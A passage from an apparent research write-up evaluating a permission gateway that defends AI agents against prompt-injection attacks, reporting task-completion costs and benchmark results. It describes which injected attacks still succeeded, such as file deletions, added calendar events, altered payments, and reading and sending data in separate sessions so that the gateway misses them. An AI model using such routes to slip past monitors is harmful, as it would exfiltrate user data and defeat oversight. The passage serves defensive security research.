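Overall, the agent completed 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks in the strict setting and 8.6 points fewer in the interactive one. The simulated approvals therefore recovered about 5 points. Real approvals would take time, and a person might refuse a legitimate request or approve an attack.

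The remaining 8.6 points probably come mostly from the other checks, including forbidden pairs that a legitimate task needed. A company could exempt more pairs to recover some of this work, but it would lose protection in those sessions.

### Attacks that still succeeded

Eighteen of the 609 inserted attacks succeeded. In four of them, the agent deleted a file because the list of forbidden pairs didn't include `read` with `delete`. Adding that pair would have stopped these four attacks, but it would also have prevented users from looking at a file before deleting it.

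It is hard to know when such a list is complete. Muruaga measures coverage as the share of identified bad outcomes that the rules prevent. The office rules scored 100%, yet the four deletions happened in that environment, presumably because nobody had listed deletion after reading as a bad outcome. On InjecAgent, the complete list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing a single pair let 39.9% of them through.

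The other 14 attacks succeeded because the action types were too coarse. In 12, the attacker added a calendar event, and in two, the attacker changed a scheduled payment. The user's own task involved the same type of action, so the intent check couldn't distinguish the attacker's request from the user's. On ASB, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because the test setup had classified two data-export tools as `write`. If the tools had been labeled correctly, an existing forbidden pair would have blocked these attacks.

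APC also has little effect on attacks that need only one permitted action. InjecAgent includes 510 attacks that do direct harm, and the rules still allowed 60.4% of them. APC doesn't examine the arguments of each call in detail, so if an agent may send payments, the gateway may not distinguish the electricity company's account from the attacker's. Muruaga leaves checking arguments to other tools. AgentCap's check on where each argument came from would catch some of these attacks.

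Muruaga's threat model assumes that an attacker controls only one principal in the chain. Within a session, a second compromised agent doesn't help the attacker get around a forbidden pair, because both agents share one history. It could help the attacker exceed a budget if the gateway counts each worker's spending separately. Muruaga identifies coordination across sessions as the main remaining risk. One agent could read the contract and pass the text to another through a channel that the gateway doesn't monitor. The second agent could then email it in a different session, where the history contains no `read`. When Muruaga tested splitting a read and a send between sessions, the gateway allowed both.

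*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a monitor can't identify some policy violations from any single run without false alarms, because they appear only when it compares runs. Sharing one APC history across all sessions would be impractical. Within a day the history would probably contain almost every action type, and the gateway would refuse nearly any action that appeared in a forbidden pair. Muruaga instead proposes a lasting record of how sessions are connected, but hasn't built it yet.
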